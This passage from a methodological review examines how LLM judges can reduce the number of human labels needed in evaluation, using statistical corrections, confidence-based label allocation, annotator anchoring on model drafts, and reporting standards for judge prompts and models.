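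Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts consistently helped. With Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 or Claude 3.5. The factor also rarely exceeded 2 within MMLU's 57 individual subjects. It did so in no subject when GPT-4 judged Claude and Llama, which were both stronger, in six when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama judged GPT-4.

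These models are two years old. The limit depends on the judge's error rate relative to that of the model it evaluates, so better judges could in principle have made it irrelevant, but evaluators now use judges on better models too.

### Counting labels or calibrating with them

Two studies with newer judges address a slightly different question. Lee and colleagues suppose that evaluators have the budget for a fixed number of human labels, which they can either count directly, as in an ordinary human evaluation, or use to apply a Rogan-Gladen correction to a very large number of the judge's verdicts.

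Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to count how many of the labelled answers were correct. With a large random calibration set and unlimited verdicts, its factor is ρ²/(1 − ρ²). This is exactly 1 less than the PPI++ ceiling, because PPI++ uses the same labels for both purposes. The adviser's 200 labels are worth 125 under Rogan-Gladen and 325 under PPI++. Calibrating the judge with Rogan-Gladen therefore beats counting the labels only if ρ² is above 0.5, which is equivalent to a PPI++ ceiling above 2.

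Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and just above that threshold only systems with a true rate near 50% qualify. At 90%, the favourable region covers true rates from 17% to 83%. They tested seven judges using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. None fell inside the region, although Claude Opus 4.6 was near the boundary. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did qualify. With PPI++, the seven judges could still save labels on Arena, but no more than half.

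In a larger test, reported in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, answer 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model then checked the other seven models' answers. Only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model had a Rogan-Gladen factor above 1. The best was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B. On 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro, no pair had a factor above 1.

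Choi and colleagues did not test PPI++, but an upper limit for it can be worked out from their figures. They assumed an ideal split of the labels between right and wrong answers, which can only raise the Rogan-Gladen factor, so the PPI++ ceiling is at most 1 higher than the factor they report. That makes it at most 2.45 for the best pair, and at most 2 for the 50 other MMLU-Pro pairs and every MMMU-Pro pair. The limit of two held in nearly all of these cases, including many where the judge was the stronger model and the theorem did not require it. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 87% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 81%. When Sonnet judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but its factor was 0.25, which caps PPI++ at 1.25.

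Multiple-choice questions are hard for a judge because checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving one. Human preferences may be harder still. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences. If its errors were evenly balanced and each side won about half of the comparisons, ρ² would be only 0.13, a saving of 13% of the human labels. By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5's 60% agreement on the research proposals in *TASTE* would save 4% of the experts' labels, which are among the most expensive in any of the studies so far.

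### Where a judge saves more

Savings can be much larger when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A judge may grade far more accurately than it could do the task itself if it has a precise rubric, a source document or a lawyer's reference answer, or if it was trained on plenty of data for one kind of grading. If the adviser's judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, its ρ² would be 0.80 and its ceiling about 5.

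Some judges are already that good. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on clear criteria for research reports. If its sensitivity and specificity were equal, the ceiling would depend on how many criteria the evaluated system met.

| Share of criteria met | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 80% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 1.8 |

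The judge is equally accurate in every row, but it saves less labelling as the system being evaluated improves. A team that gets a factor of 5 on an early version should not expect the same factor a year later, unless it makes the questions harder or the judge improves too. Strong judges are still useful for evaluating weak models, and many companies deploy small models to save money.

### What the saving is worth

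Suppose a human label on one of the adviser's answers costs $5 and a judge's verdict costs 2 cents. The judge has to grade the 200 labelled answers as well as the 2,000 unlabelled ones.

| For a margin of 5.5 points | Human labels | Verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 308 | 0 | $1,540 |
| People and judge, with PPI++ | 200 | 2,200 | $1,044 |

The judge saves $496, about a third of the cost. Its verdicts cost only $44, so a cheaper judge would add almost nothing to the saving, but a more accurate one could add more.

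Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. If people label a random share of the items that the judge grades, and the judge's verdicts are first converted into calibrated probabilities, the best share is

√(cost of a verdict / cost of a label × (1 − ρ²) / ρ²).

For the adviser this is 8%, close to the 9% in the table, and moving to the best split would save about another dollar. The adviser's judge saves money as long as a verdict costs less than about 12% of the price of a human label. At $5 a label, the evaluators could spend up to 60 cents per verdict, enough for a judge that retrieves documents or runs code. At 2 cents a verdict, the judge saves money only if a human label costs more than 16.5 cents.

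Real labelling costs fall on both sides of that line. In Faggioli and colleagues' example, search assessors cost about 17 cents per document, so a judge like the adviser's would save almost nothing. The business experts who graded answers for *EuroExec* spent over 45 minutes on each grade, so even a judge with a modest ρ² would be worth paying for.

Choi and colleagues calculated similar break-even prices from the standard fees for model access in October 2026. For their six favourable pairs, the judge paid off once a human label cost more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55. For the other 50 pairs, it did not pay off at any label price. This result is too pessimistic for evaluators who use PPI++, because any judge that correlates at all with human labels then pays off if labels are expensive enough. But the calculation also understates the judge's cost, because it leaves out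 the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate the judge.

### The cost of checking the judge

PPI++ uses the calibration labels to measure the judge's errors, so the $1,044 includes that check. A team that wants to replace its annotators altogether has to pay for a separate test. Three lawyers labelling 100 answers each for the alt-test would cost $1,500, about three times what the judge saves on one system with PPI++. The average cost per system would fall quickly if the team evaluated many systems, because each further system would need only $44 of verdicts. But those scores would be uncorrected, and the judge's 6-point bias is larger than the 5.5-point margin the team wanted.

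Published savings often leave such costs out. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, and needed only about 40% of the usual budget for a typical error of 5 points. The expensive rater was Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than a person, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict Gemini's labels. The method also sent more of the difficult items to the expensive rater, using settings taken from comparisons of other models. When they had no such data, Angelopoulos and colleagues first bought 200 expensive labels to choose the settings. An error of 5 points takes at most 100 expensive labels with no judge at all, so choosing the settings would have cost at least twice as much as doing the whole evaluation without a judge. The 200 labels do count towards the final estimate, so the method still saves money for evaluators who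 need much greater precision.

The size of the saving also depends on the baseline. In their experiment with five systems, Landesberg and Narayan report 94% ranking accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of full labelling, with GPT-5's expensive labels on only 5% of the items. But evaluators without a judge could also label only 5%, at a twentieth of the cost of full labelling. The useful comparison is between methods that reach the same precision, and the fourteenfold saving isn't based on one. Landesberg and Narayan also calculate that the best share of items to label for precision would have been 17%.

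In their analysis, if one calibration set serves several systems, the best number of labels grows only with the square root of the number of systems. Four systems then need twice as many labels as one, or half as many per system. This saving holds only if the judge errs in the same way on all of them.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that evaluators who keep updating a ranking must also keep sampling human judgements for their inferences to remain reliable, unless the judge is perfect. With a good judge, they can sample less often.

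A judge that grades quickly still saves few labels if its ρ² is low. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge took 96% less time to grade than experts did. It also cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that models could replace 9% to 33% of the annotation effort in software engineering research without significantly changing agreement, if people handled the cases where the model was unsure.

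Azamnouri and colleagues' study saved no human labelling, because two people and a language model each labelled all 1,000 job advertisements for the skills required. On the advertisements for machine learning jobs, the kappa between the two people was 0.97 for one skill and 0.91 for the other, while the kappa between the best models and the people was 0.68 to 0.75. Azamnouri and colleagues regard the full human labelling as a validation that would let later projects use people only for borderline cases and occasional checks. Any saving therefore depends on somebody reusing the same set-up on similar advertisements before the models or the task change.

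## How can people label fewer items, and label them faster?

In the calculations so far, people labelled a random sample of the adviser's answers, starting from a blank form. Evaluators can reduce this work by sending people mainly the answers that the judge is likely to get wrong, or by giving them draft labels to correct, but both methods can distort the score.

### Accepting only confident verdicts

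In selective evaluation, evaluators accept a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses human labels to set this threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate.

Suppose the adviser's judge gives a confidence score with each verdict, and the evaluators call the top 60% of the 200 labelled answers "confident" and the rest "unsure".

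| | Answers | Judge wrong | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident pass | 80 | 8 | 90% |
| Confident fail | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| Unsure pass | 52 | 16 | 69% |
| Unsure fail | 28 | 8 | 71% |

The judge agrees with people on 90% of the 120 confident answers, but that is a small sample. Even if the true error rate were 14.5%, there would be a 10% chance of seeing 12 errors or fewer. The evaluators can therefore claim at least 85% agreement on confident answers, but not 90%.

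Jung and colleagues make this calculation for a very strict threshold, then for progressively looser ones. They stop at the last threshold where the upper limit on the error rate is still below α, the error rate they will tolerate. The accepted verdicts then agree with people at least 1 − α of the time, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk that the calibration set was misleading by chance. The guarantee assumes that new items resemble the calibration set, although it also held in a test where the calibration answers and the new answers came from different chatbots.

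If the confidence scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but few verdicts reach the threshold. Jung and colleagues measured GPT-4-turbo's confidence on AlpacaEval in two ways, by taking the probability it assigned to its verdict and by asking it to state a number. Both measures were on average about 0.22 away from its actual rate of agreement with people. They then prompted it five times, each time with five examples of one person's past choices, and averaged the probabilities. These "simulated annotators" reduced the gap to 0.095. Most of the improvement probably comes from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating real people, because examples with randomly assigned choices reduced the gap to 0.113.

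An item can also go to a stronger judge when the first judge's confidence is low, which is called escalation. Jung and colleagues started with the small model Mistral-7B and passed its low-confidence comparisons to GPT-3.5-turbo, then passed those that were still low-confidence to GPT-4-turbo. They left a comparison unjudged if all three models had low confidence. They set the confidence thresholds with 500 human-labelled comparisons and a δ of 10%, and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

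| Test | Target agreement | Comparisons judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, one prompt per judge | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

Without abstaining, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on only about 78% of the Arena comparisons.

The cascade can lower or raise computing costs, depending on the set-up. At the 80% target, it cost 22% as much as having GPT-4-turbo judge everything. At the 85% target, with five simulated annotators, it cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo call per comparison. With one prompt per judge, it would have cost 66% as much as that single call and still judged 61% of the comparisons, so the extra simulated annotators were hardly worth their cost.

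Model calls are cheap, but people still have to provide the 500 calibration labels and judge the comparisons that the models don't, which were 37% of the total at the 85% target. Those comparisons are also harder for people. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes per comparison, an average of 82% of voters sided with the majority on the comparisons the models left unjudged, compared with 90% on the ones they judged.

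Selective evaluation suits tasks that need a dependable label for each item. It is less suitable for estimating an average, because the remaining errors may not cancel out. If the adviser's evaluators accepted every confident verdict and had people label every unsure answer, the score would be 62% instead of 60%, because the judge wrongly passes 8 confident answers and wrongly fails only 4. Leaving out the unsure answers would be worse, giving a score of 67%, the share of confident answers that the judge passes.

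### Replacing one rating out of several

Many studies collect several ratings per item, and a model could supply one of them. The estimate that models can replace 9% to 33% of annotation effort in software engineering refers to this arrangement. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) replaced one human rating per item with GPT-4's on ten tasks and checked whether Krippendorff's alpha changed significantly.

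| Task | Ratings per item | Items on which GPT-4 could replace one rating | Total effort saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries: accuracy, adequacy, conciseness | 3 | 100% | 33% |
| Code summaries: similarity | 3 | 50% | 16.5% |
| Similarity of two functions (three questions) | 3 | 100% | 33% |
| Misleading variable names | 11 | 100% | 9% |
| Cause and effect in software requirements | 2 | 60% | 30% |
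| Whether a code change fixes a warning | 2 | 50% | 25% |

The savings depend mostly on how many human ratings each item had, since replacing one of three saves 33% of the ratings and replacing one of eleven saves 9%. On seven of the ten tasks, GPT-4 could replace one human rating on every item. Selecting items by GPT-4's confidence mattered only on the other three, where GPT-4 could replace a rating on the 50% to 60% of items it answered most confidently.

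The test was lenient. Ahmed and colleagues considered a replacement safe if agreement stayed within the confidence interval for human agreement, and this interval was wide for small datasets such as the 40 variable names. With 11 ratings per item, replacing one would also change agreement little. On the code warnings, the average alpha between a person and one of the three best models was 0.15, compared with 0.80 between the two people, yet the test still counted half of one person's ratings as safe to replace.

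Ahmed and colleagues warn against replacing more than one human rater with a model. Models agree with one another more than with people, so adding a second model could raise the measured agreement without improving the labels. The researchers looked for a confidence level above which GPT-4 consistently matched the human majority, but found one only for judging the similarity of functions.

They suggest testing whether a task is suitable by having several models label it and checking that alpha among the models exceeds 0.5. Across the ten tasks, models tended to agree more with people on the tasks where they agreed more with one another (rank correlation 0.65). But on the conciseness of code summaries, alpha was 0.74 among the models and 0.21 between models and people. People also agreed little with one another on that task (0.24).

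### Choosing which items people label

Evaluators who need an average score can label far fewer items, as long as they account for how they chose the items. Suppose they want to see many bad answers, so people label 150 answers that the adviser's judge failed and 50 that it passed. People would call about 18% of the failed answers and 82% of the passed ones correct. The plain average of the 200 labels would be 34%, although the true rate is 60%. The judge failed 34% of all answers and passed 66%, so weighting each group by its share gives 0.34 × 18% + 0.66 × 82%, or about 60%.

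The same principle works for single items. If an answer had probability π of going to a person, its label must count as 1/π answers. Every answer therefore needs some chance of selection. If people see only the answers the judge is unsure about, weighting can't reveal its mistakes on the ones it is confident about.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, combine such weighting with the idea behind PPI++. If *j* is the model's label for an item and *h* is the human label, each labelled item contributes

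λ*j* + (*h* − λ*j*)/π,

each unlabelled item contributes λ*j*, and the estimate is the average over all items. It is correct on average however bad the model's labels are. The best π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, so an answer with a 30% chance of a judge error should be about 1.7 times as likely to go to a person as one with a 10% chance. Gligorić and colleagues predict the error from the confidence that the model states, and update the prediction as human labels arrive. In three tests, on politeness, stance and political bias in texts, the method needed over 25% fewer human labels than the alternatives. The factor-of-two limit on label savings assumes a random sample, so it does not apply here.

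The benefit depends on whether confidence predicts errors, as it did in those three tests. On the chatbot comparisons in AlpacaEval, however, Jung and colleagues found that in pairs of one verdict that matched people's and one that did not, GPT-4-turbo stated higher confidence in the matching verdict only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gligorić and colleagues choose λ so that bad model labels cannot make the estimate worse than using the same human labels alone. But if the confidence scores are misleading, those human labels may be less informative than randomly chosen ones.

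Starting with a random batch is therefore sensible. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) does this when estimating how different demographic groups would label a text. The random batch shows which groups' answers the model predicts worst, and the method then spends more of the remaining budget on annotators from those groups.

Stratified sampling is a simpler version of the same idea. Evaluators divide the items into groups, label some in each, and weight each group's result by the group's size. Shen and colleagues use the judge's confidence to form groups of equal size, then either label the same number of items in each group or label more in the groups whose labels are less certain.

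Evaluators can also choose the items that best separate the systems being compared. A question that every system answers equally well doesn't help rank them. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, choose items on which automatic scores vary most between systems, or on which the systems' outputs differ most. They also use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. On machine translation and summarization, about 70% of the test data gave the same result as the full set. Items chosen this way are suitable for ranking systems, but the average score on them may not reflect ordinary use.

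Skipping items that look perfect saves a similar amount. In Zouhar and colleagues' study of pre-marked translation errors, GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of the passages, and the translators added none in 88% of those. Dropping the passages GPT-4 left unmarked, or automatically giving them full marks, changed the order of only one pair of systems. However, the translators had seen that GPT-4 marked nothing, which may have made them less likely to look for errors.

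### Correcting a draft

Simplifying the annotation form can save more time than adding a model. In an established method for evaluating translations, experts mark each error and record its type and severity. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) replaces the error type with an overall score for the translation. Annotators were 32% faster with this form and agreed with one another more.

Zouhar and colleagues started from that simpler form and added error marks pre-filled by GPT-4. This reduced the time per passage by only 10%, but the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds because the translators ended up with many more marks. The extra marks seem to have been useful, since the scores also agreed better with a separate expert evaluation.

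The pre-filled marks also made scoring more consistent. The rank correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53, and between a translator's own scores two months apart from 0.22 to 0.49. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that 2,000 assisted annotations rank the systems as reliably as 2,500 unassisted ones. Needing fewer annotations and making each one faster would together save 28% of the translators' time. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because they measure reliability by agreement with the ranking from the full set of annotations made in the same way. If GPT-4's marks favour one system, that bias would be in both the small set and the full one, so comparing them would not reveal it.

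*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) used a better measure of quality, comparing assisted annotations with ones that other translators had made and revised without a model. Assisted annotations agreed with these better than unassisted ones did in nearly every comparison, so the improvement did not come only from annotators accepting the same draft. Assistance saved little time, 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German. Translators still had many errors to add, because unassisted people found 2.7 times as many as the two models that wrote the drafts. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and better drafts might save more time.

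Crowdworkers took longer to label text with GPT-4's suggestions than without them in a preregistered experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They assigned themes to excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Each excerpt took 54 seconds without help and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions, partly because the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions.

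### Do people accept whatever the draft says?

The main objection to pre-filled labels is anchoring, and Schroeder and colleagues' experiment found a large effect. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 200 excerpts. When workers didn't see GPT-4's suggested labels, their majority vote included 40% of them. When other workers saw the suggestions, their majority vote included 81% to 87%. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

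Labels from people who have seen a model's suggestions are useless for checking that model. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. An LLM judge would also score much higher if the annotators had seen its verdicts.

Schroeder and colleagues' task had no single right answer, and the unassisted workers often disagreed, so the suggestions could influence them more than usual. Accepting a suggestion is also fine when the suggestion is right. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), assessors judged whether cited documents supported the answers of search systems. They gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time when working from scratch and 72% when editing its labels. Anchoring could explain the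 increase, but an independent assessor who reviewed disagreements gave labels closer to GPT-4o's than to the original assessors', so some of the accepted labels may have been improvements.

Planting mistakes in the draft avoids this ambiguity. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to one document in each language pair, at places where none of three translators had seen a problem. The translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Individual translators differed widely. The median English–German translator left 13.5% unchanged, while one left 78.8%.

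A draft can also mislead annotators by leaving out an error. Zouhar and colleagues planted obvious errors that GPT-4's marks did not cover, such as nonsense about squirrels at the end of a sentence about a meeting. Translators with pre-filled marks flagged 71% of them, compared with 56% of those working from scratch, so the draft did not stop them from reading the unmarked text. However, they were less likely to give the damaged version a lower score (76% compared with 86%).

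People miss more errors when spotting them takes judgement. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count. Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of the misses came from anchoring, since some people would have misapplied the rules without a suggestion. Either way, an annotator's approval is weak evidence on points that take judgement, which a judge of legal advice is likely to get wrong.

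### Ways to limit anchoring

Encouraging effort or caution has had little effect. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no effect, and neither did showing three wrong suggestions at the start. Workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study accepted suggestions about as often whether or not the suggestions were labelled on screen as coming from AI. Beck and colleagues found that people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors, but fewer than half of the workers had answered the survey on attitudes to AI. Selecting annotators by attitude could also bias labels on other tasks.

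The form of the help may matter more. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts that a model was unsure about. Those who saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people wherever the model was wrong. Showing two contrasting outputs seemed to reduce this problem. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations built from extracts of the evidence did not increase reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice without an explanation. These results are compatible, since the verdict may cause most of the anchoring whether or not evidence comes with it. Highlighting the relevant passages without giving a verdict might therefore be safer, but neither paper tests that directly.

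Another safeguard is to delay the suggestion until the annotator has chosen a label. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels, and it recommends such "forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice. The delay saves no time, because the annotator must still label each item unaided, but the suggestion then serves as a second check, which can improve the labels. Riley and colleagues' translators added 30% to 41% more marks when they simply went over their own work again.

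Planted errors show which annotators accept too much, but they take up labelling time. Zouhar and colleagues used 12 for every 100 passages, which took about as much time as the pre-filled marks saved.

Evaluators can measure how much the judge's suggestions change the labels by hiding the suggestions from annotators on a random subset of items. This blind subset has to be large to detect moderate anchoring. If the lawyers checking the adviser accepted a quarter of the judge's mistakes, their agreement with the judge would rise from 82% to 86.5%. With 100 blind and 100 assisted labels, the margin of error on that difference would be 10 points. Reducing it to 4.5 points would take about 500 of each.

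Evaluators can also use a model to reduce the workload without showing assessors its labels. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which a model removes some passages from the pool and assessors judge the rest as usual. The assessors cannot copy the model's labels because they never see them, but nobody checks the passages that the model removed.

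Regardless of the safeguard, the model that writes the drafts should be unrelated to the systems under evaluation. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, translators who edited GPT-4's marks ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. The paper suggests using different models for drafting the marks and translating.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the adviser's evaluators again have $1,044. That pays for the judge's verdicts on a new batch of 2,200 answers and for 200 human labels at $5 each. From the earlier labels, the evaluators can estimate how often the judge errs at each level of confidence. They can then group the new answers by the judge's confidence and divide the labels among the groups using Neyman allocation, a standard rule for stratified sampling. Each group gets labels in proportion to its size times √(*e*(1 − *e*)), where *e* is the judge's error rate in that group.

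| Group | Answers | Judge's error rate | Labels in proportion to size | Labels by the rule | Humans say correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident pass | 880 | 10% | 80 | 66 | 90% |
| Confident fail | 440 | 10% | 40 | 33 | 10% |
| Unsure pass | 572 | 31% | 52 | 66 | 69% |
| Unsure fail | 308 | 29% | 28 | 35 | 29% |

Within each group, the evaluators choose the answers at random. They then weight the percentages in the last column by group size and add them: 0.40 × 90% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.26 × 69% + 0.14 × 29% = 60%. If the judge's error rates have changed since the earlier labels were collected, the allocation will be less efficient, but the estimate will still be right on average because it uses only the new labels.

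| Use of 200 human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Random sample, judge ignored | 6.8 points |
| Random sample with PPI++ | 5.5 points |
| Four groups, labels in proportion to size | 5.3 points |
| Four groups, labels by the rule | 5.2 points |

Most of the gain comes from using the judge's verdicts, and the judge's confidence adds only a little. Confidence would add more if it predicted errors better. For example, if the error rate were 5% in the confident groups and about 38% in the unsure ones, with the same number of errors overall, the margin would be 4.7 points.

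The evaluators could also show the judge's verdicts to the lawyers. If this made labelling 10% faster, as in Zouhar and colleagues' study, the same money would buy 222 labels. But suppose the lawyers then accepted a quarter of the judge's mistakes, about the share of false marks that Riley and colleagues' English–German translators kept. The estimate would move from 60% to 61.5%. The lawyers' labels would also be closer to the judge's, which would shrink the reported margin to 4.5 points and make the result look more precise than it is. Counting both bias and sampling error, the typical error would be 2.8 points, compared with 2.7 for the 200 blind labels. With twice the money for labels, the typical errors would be 2.3 and 1.9 points. The gap would widen because extra labels do not reduce the bias. In this example, it would be better for the lawyers to label without seeing the verdicts.

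If the developers instead want to find bad advice that the judge let through, people should read the unsure passes first. For every $100 spent, they would find about six wrong answers there, compared with two among the confident passes.

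## What should be reported about a judge's prompt, model and checks?

The PPI++ estimate of the adviser's true rate is 60%, plus or minus 5.5 points. To check that figure, a reader needs to know how the judge and the lawyers chose their labels and how the evaluators combined them. Published papers often leave out much of this.

### What papers leave out

*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) audited 55 papers on systems that work in several steps, such as retrieving documents or calling tools, and found that 75% lacked randomness controls and 61% lacked intermediate traces, which record what a system did before its final output. Without a trace, someone who reruns the system and gets a different result cannot tell which step caused the difference.

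Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) compared what papers report with what reviewers expect in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*. They read 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences and surveyed members of the conferences' review committees. The table uses the 89 complete survey responses from people with relevant experience.

| Item | Papers that report it | Reviewers who call it essential |
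|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92% | 98% |
| Exact version | 16% | 82% |
| Full prompt, word for word | 58% | 69% |
| Prompts as a threat to validity | 22% | 61% |

Korn and colleagues counted a version only if the paper gave a dated release or a similar identifier, so "GPT-3.5" did not qualify. Many of the papers probably date from mid-2024 or earlier, and practice may have improved since. Only 17% of the 612 reviewers they contacted responded, and reviewers who care about prompts were probably more likely to respond. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of 66 points on the exact version.

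Model developers seem to report even less. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the output length limit, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outside party reported, the outside reports gave 17% of the basic settings on average and the developers' reports gave none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database doesn't cover, since it draws partly on public leaderboards.

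The human labels behind a judge are often poorly documented too. Mei and colleagues checked their 284 papers for 20 items and counted even a brief mention. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16 items, but the median paper reported 7. Only about half of the papers included guidelines for the annotators, 46% reported agreement between annotators, and 23% left out the number of annotators. Papers that used people to check an LLM judge were not obviously better documented than the rest.

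*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* surveys 33 papers and finds eight that report no check of their judge against human or other trusted labels. It also describes a judge that rates dialogue in five languages. The judge's developers compared it with human ratings only in English, where a judge is least likely to need checking.

### How the proposed standards differ

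Researchers have responded with several reporting standards. The longest one specifically for judges is *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), which has 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. *LLJ Cards* starts from measurement theory, which treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score in a particular setting. A judge that worked in one study therefore needs new evidence of validity in the next. This is also why the questions cover who will use the results, whose values the criteria reflect and what harm a wrong score could do.

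The *GUIDE-LLM checklist* covers research uses of language models in general, with 14 core items as a minimum and eight optional items that add context. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) separates what researchers must do from what they should do. The multilingual survey ends with a checklist. Reuel and colleagues have built software that combines existing records of models, benchmarks and test runs.

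| Standard | Rejected prompts | Open-weight alternative | Cost | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | List what was tried and, if possible, the results | Asks whether one is available | Fees and computing | Tests of validity and reliability |
| *GUIDE-LLM checklist* | Reason for the final prompt (optional) | Comparison with other models (optional) | Computing (optional) | Core item |
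| Baltes and colleagues | Explain how the final prompt was chosen | Recommended as a baseline | Discuss whether the gain justifies it | One of eight guidelines |
| Multilingual checklist | No item | Several judges, open or closed | No item | In every language, with confidence estimates |
| Reuel and colleagues | Left to other records | Notes whether weights are available | Not a basic field | Not a basic field |

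The standards disagree most about rejected prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues also want to know whether the evaluators changed the criteria during tuning and why they stopped. Reuel and colleagues leave pilot runs to records such as preregistration, a public plan filed before a study, because their software gathers only what is likely to appear in published documents. Among the reviewers Korn and colleagues surveyed, 52% called it desirable to report how authors refined their prompts and 29% called it essential. For judges, the stricter view seems right, because the prompt is part of the measuring instrument and the people who choose it often have a stake in the result.

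The multilingual checklist has no item on the prompt or the model version, but it has the strictest requirements for human checks. A team could complete all 14 core items of GUIDE-LLM after checking its judge only in English. If the adviser's developers added Spanish, they would need a new set of human labels as well as a record of the prompt.

### What each item prevents

A record can be much shorter than 45 questions if it contains only what a reader needs to repeat the grading or detect a likely error.

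A report should first give the full prompt, because small changes in wording can change scores. If a program fills in part of the prompt, readers need the template and a few completed examples. They also need the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text. Baltes and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot can give very different outputs from the same model, because Copilot automatically adds material from the user's project. An evaluator who grades through a chat product may also be using instructions that outsiders cannot see. GUIDE-LLM includes an item on whether the model had access to earlier exchanges, which matters because an excellent answer might lower the next one's score if a judge grades every answer in one long conversation.

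The rubric should be reported separately, even though it is usually part of the prompt, because two judges can score "correctness" by different criteria. The adviser's rubric ignores tone, so a rude answer passes if it gets the law right. Reporting the rubric lets readers who care about tone see that the score does not cover it.

A report should give both the dated model version and the access date, because a provider can change the system behind a model without renaming it. Some providers return a fingerprint, a code that changes with that system, which lets researchers detect a change but not restore the old system. For models with downloadable weights, a checksum identifies the exact file.

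Sampling settings, such as temperature, affect how much the verdicts vary. Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting default settings too, since providers can change them. Evaluators should also keep the raw outputs, because even at a temperature of 0, tiny rounding differences on graphics processors can change one word and then the words after it.

Reports should state how many times the judge ran, so that readers can assess whether a gap between two systems could come from variation between runs. They should also state the rule for combining runs, because it affects how many cases are flagged. MagicSchool, for example, flags a case only if every run fails it, so it can never flag more cases than a majority vote over the same runs would.

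In pairwise comparison, how an evaluation handles answer order can decide the result. Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 100 questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. A wins both times on 40 questions, B wins both times on 30, and on the other 30 the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

| Treatment of order | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 70% |
| A always second | 40% |
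| Both orders, contradictions count as ties (half a win each) | 55% |
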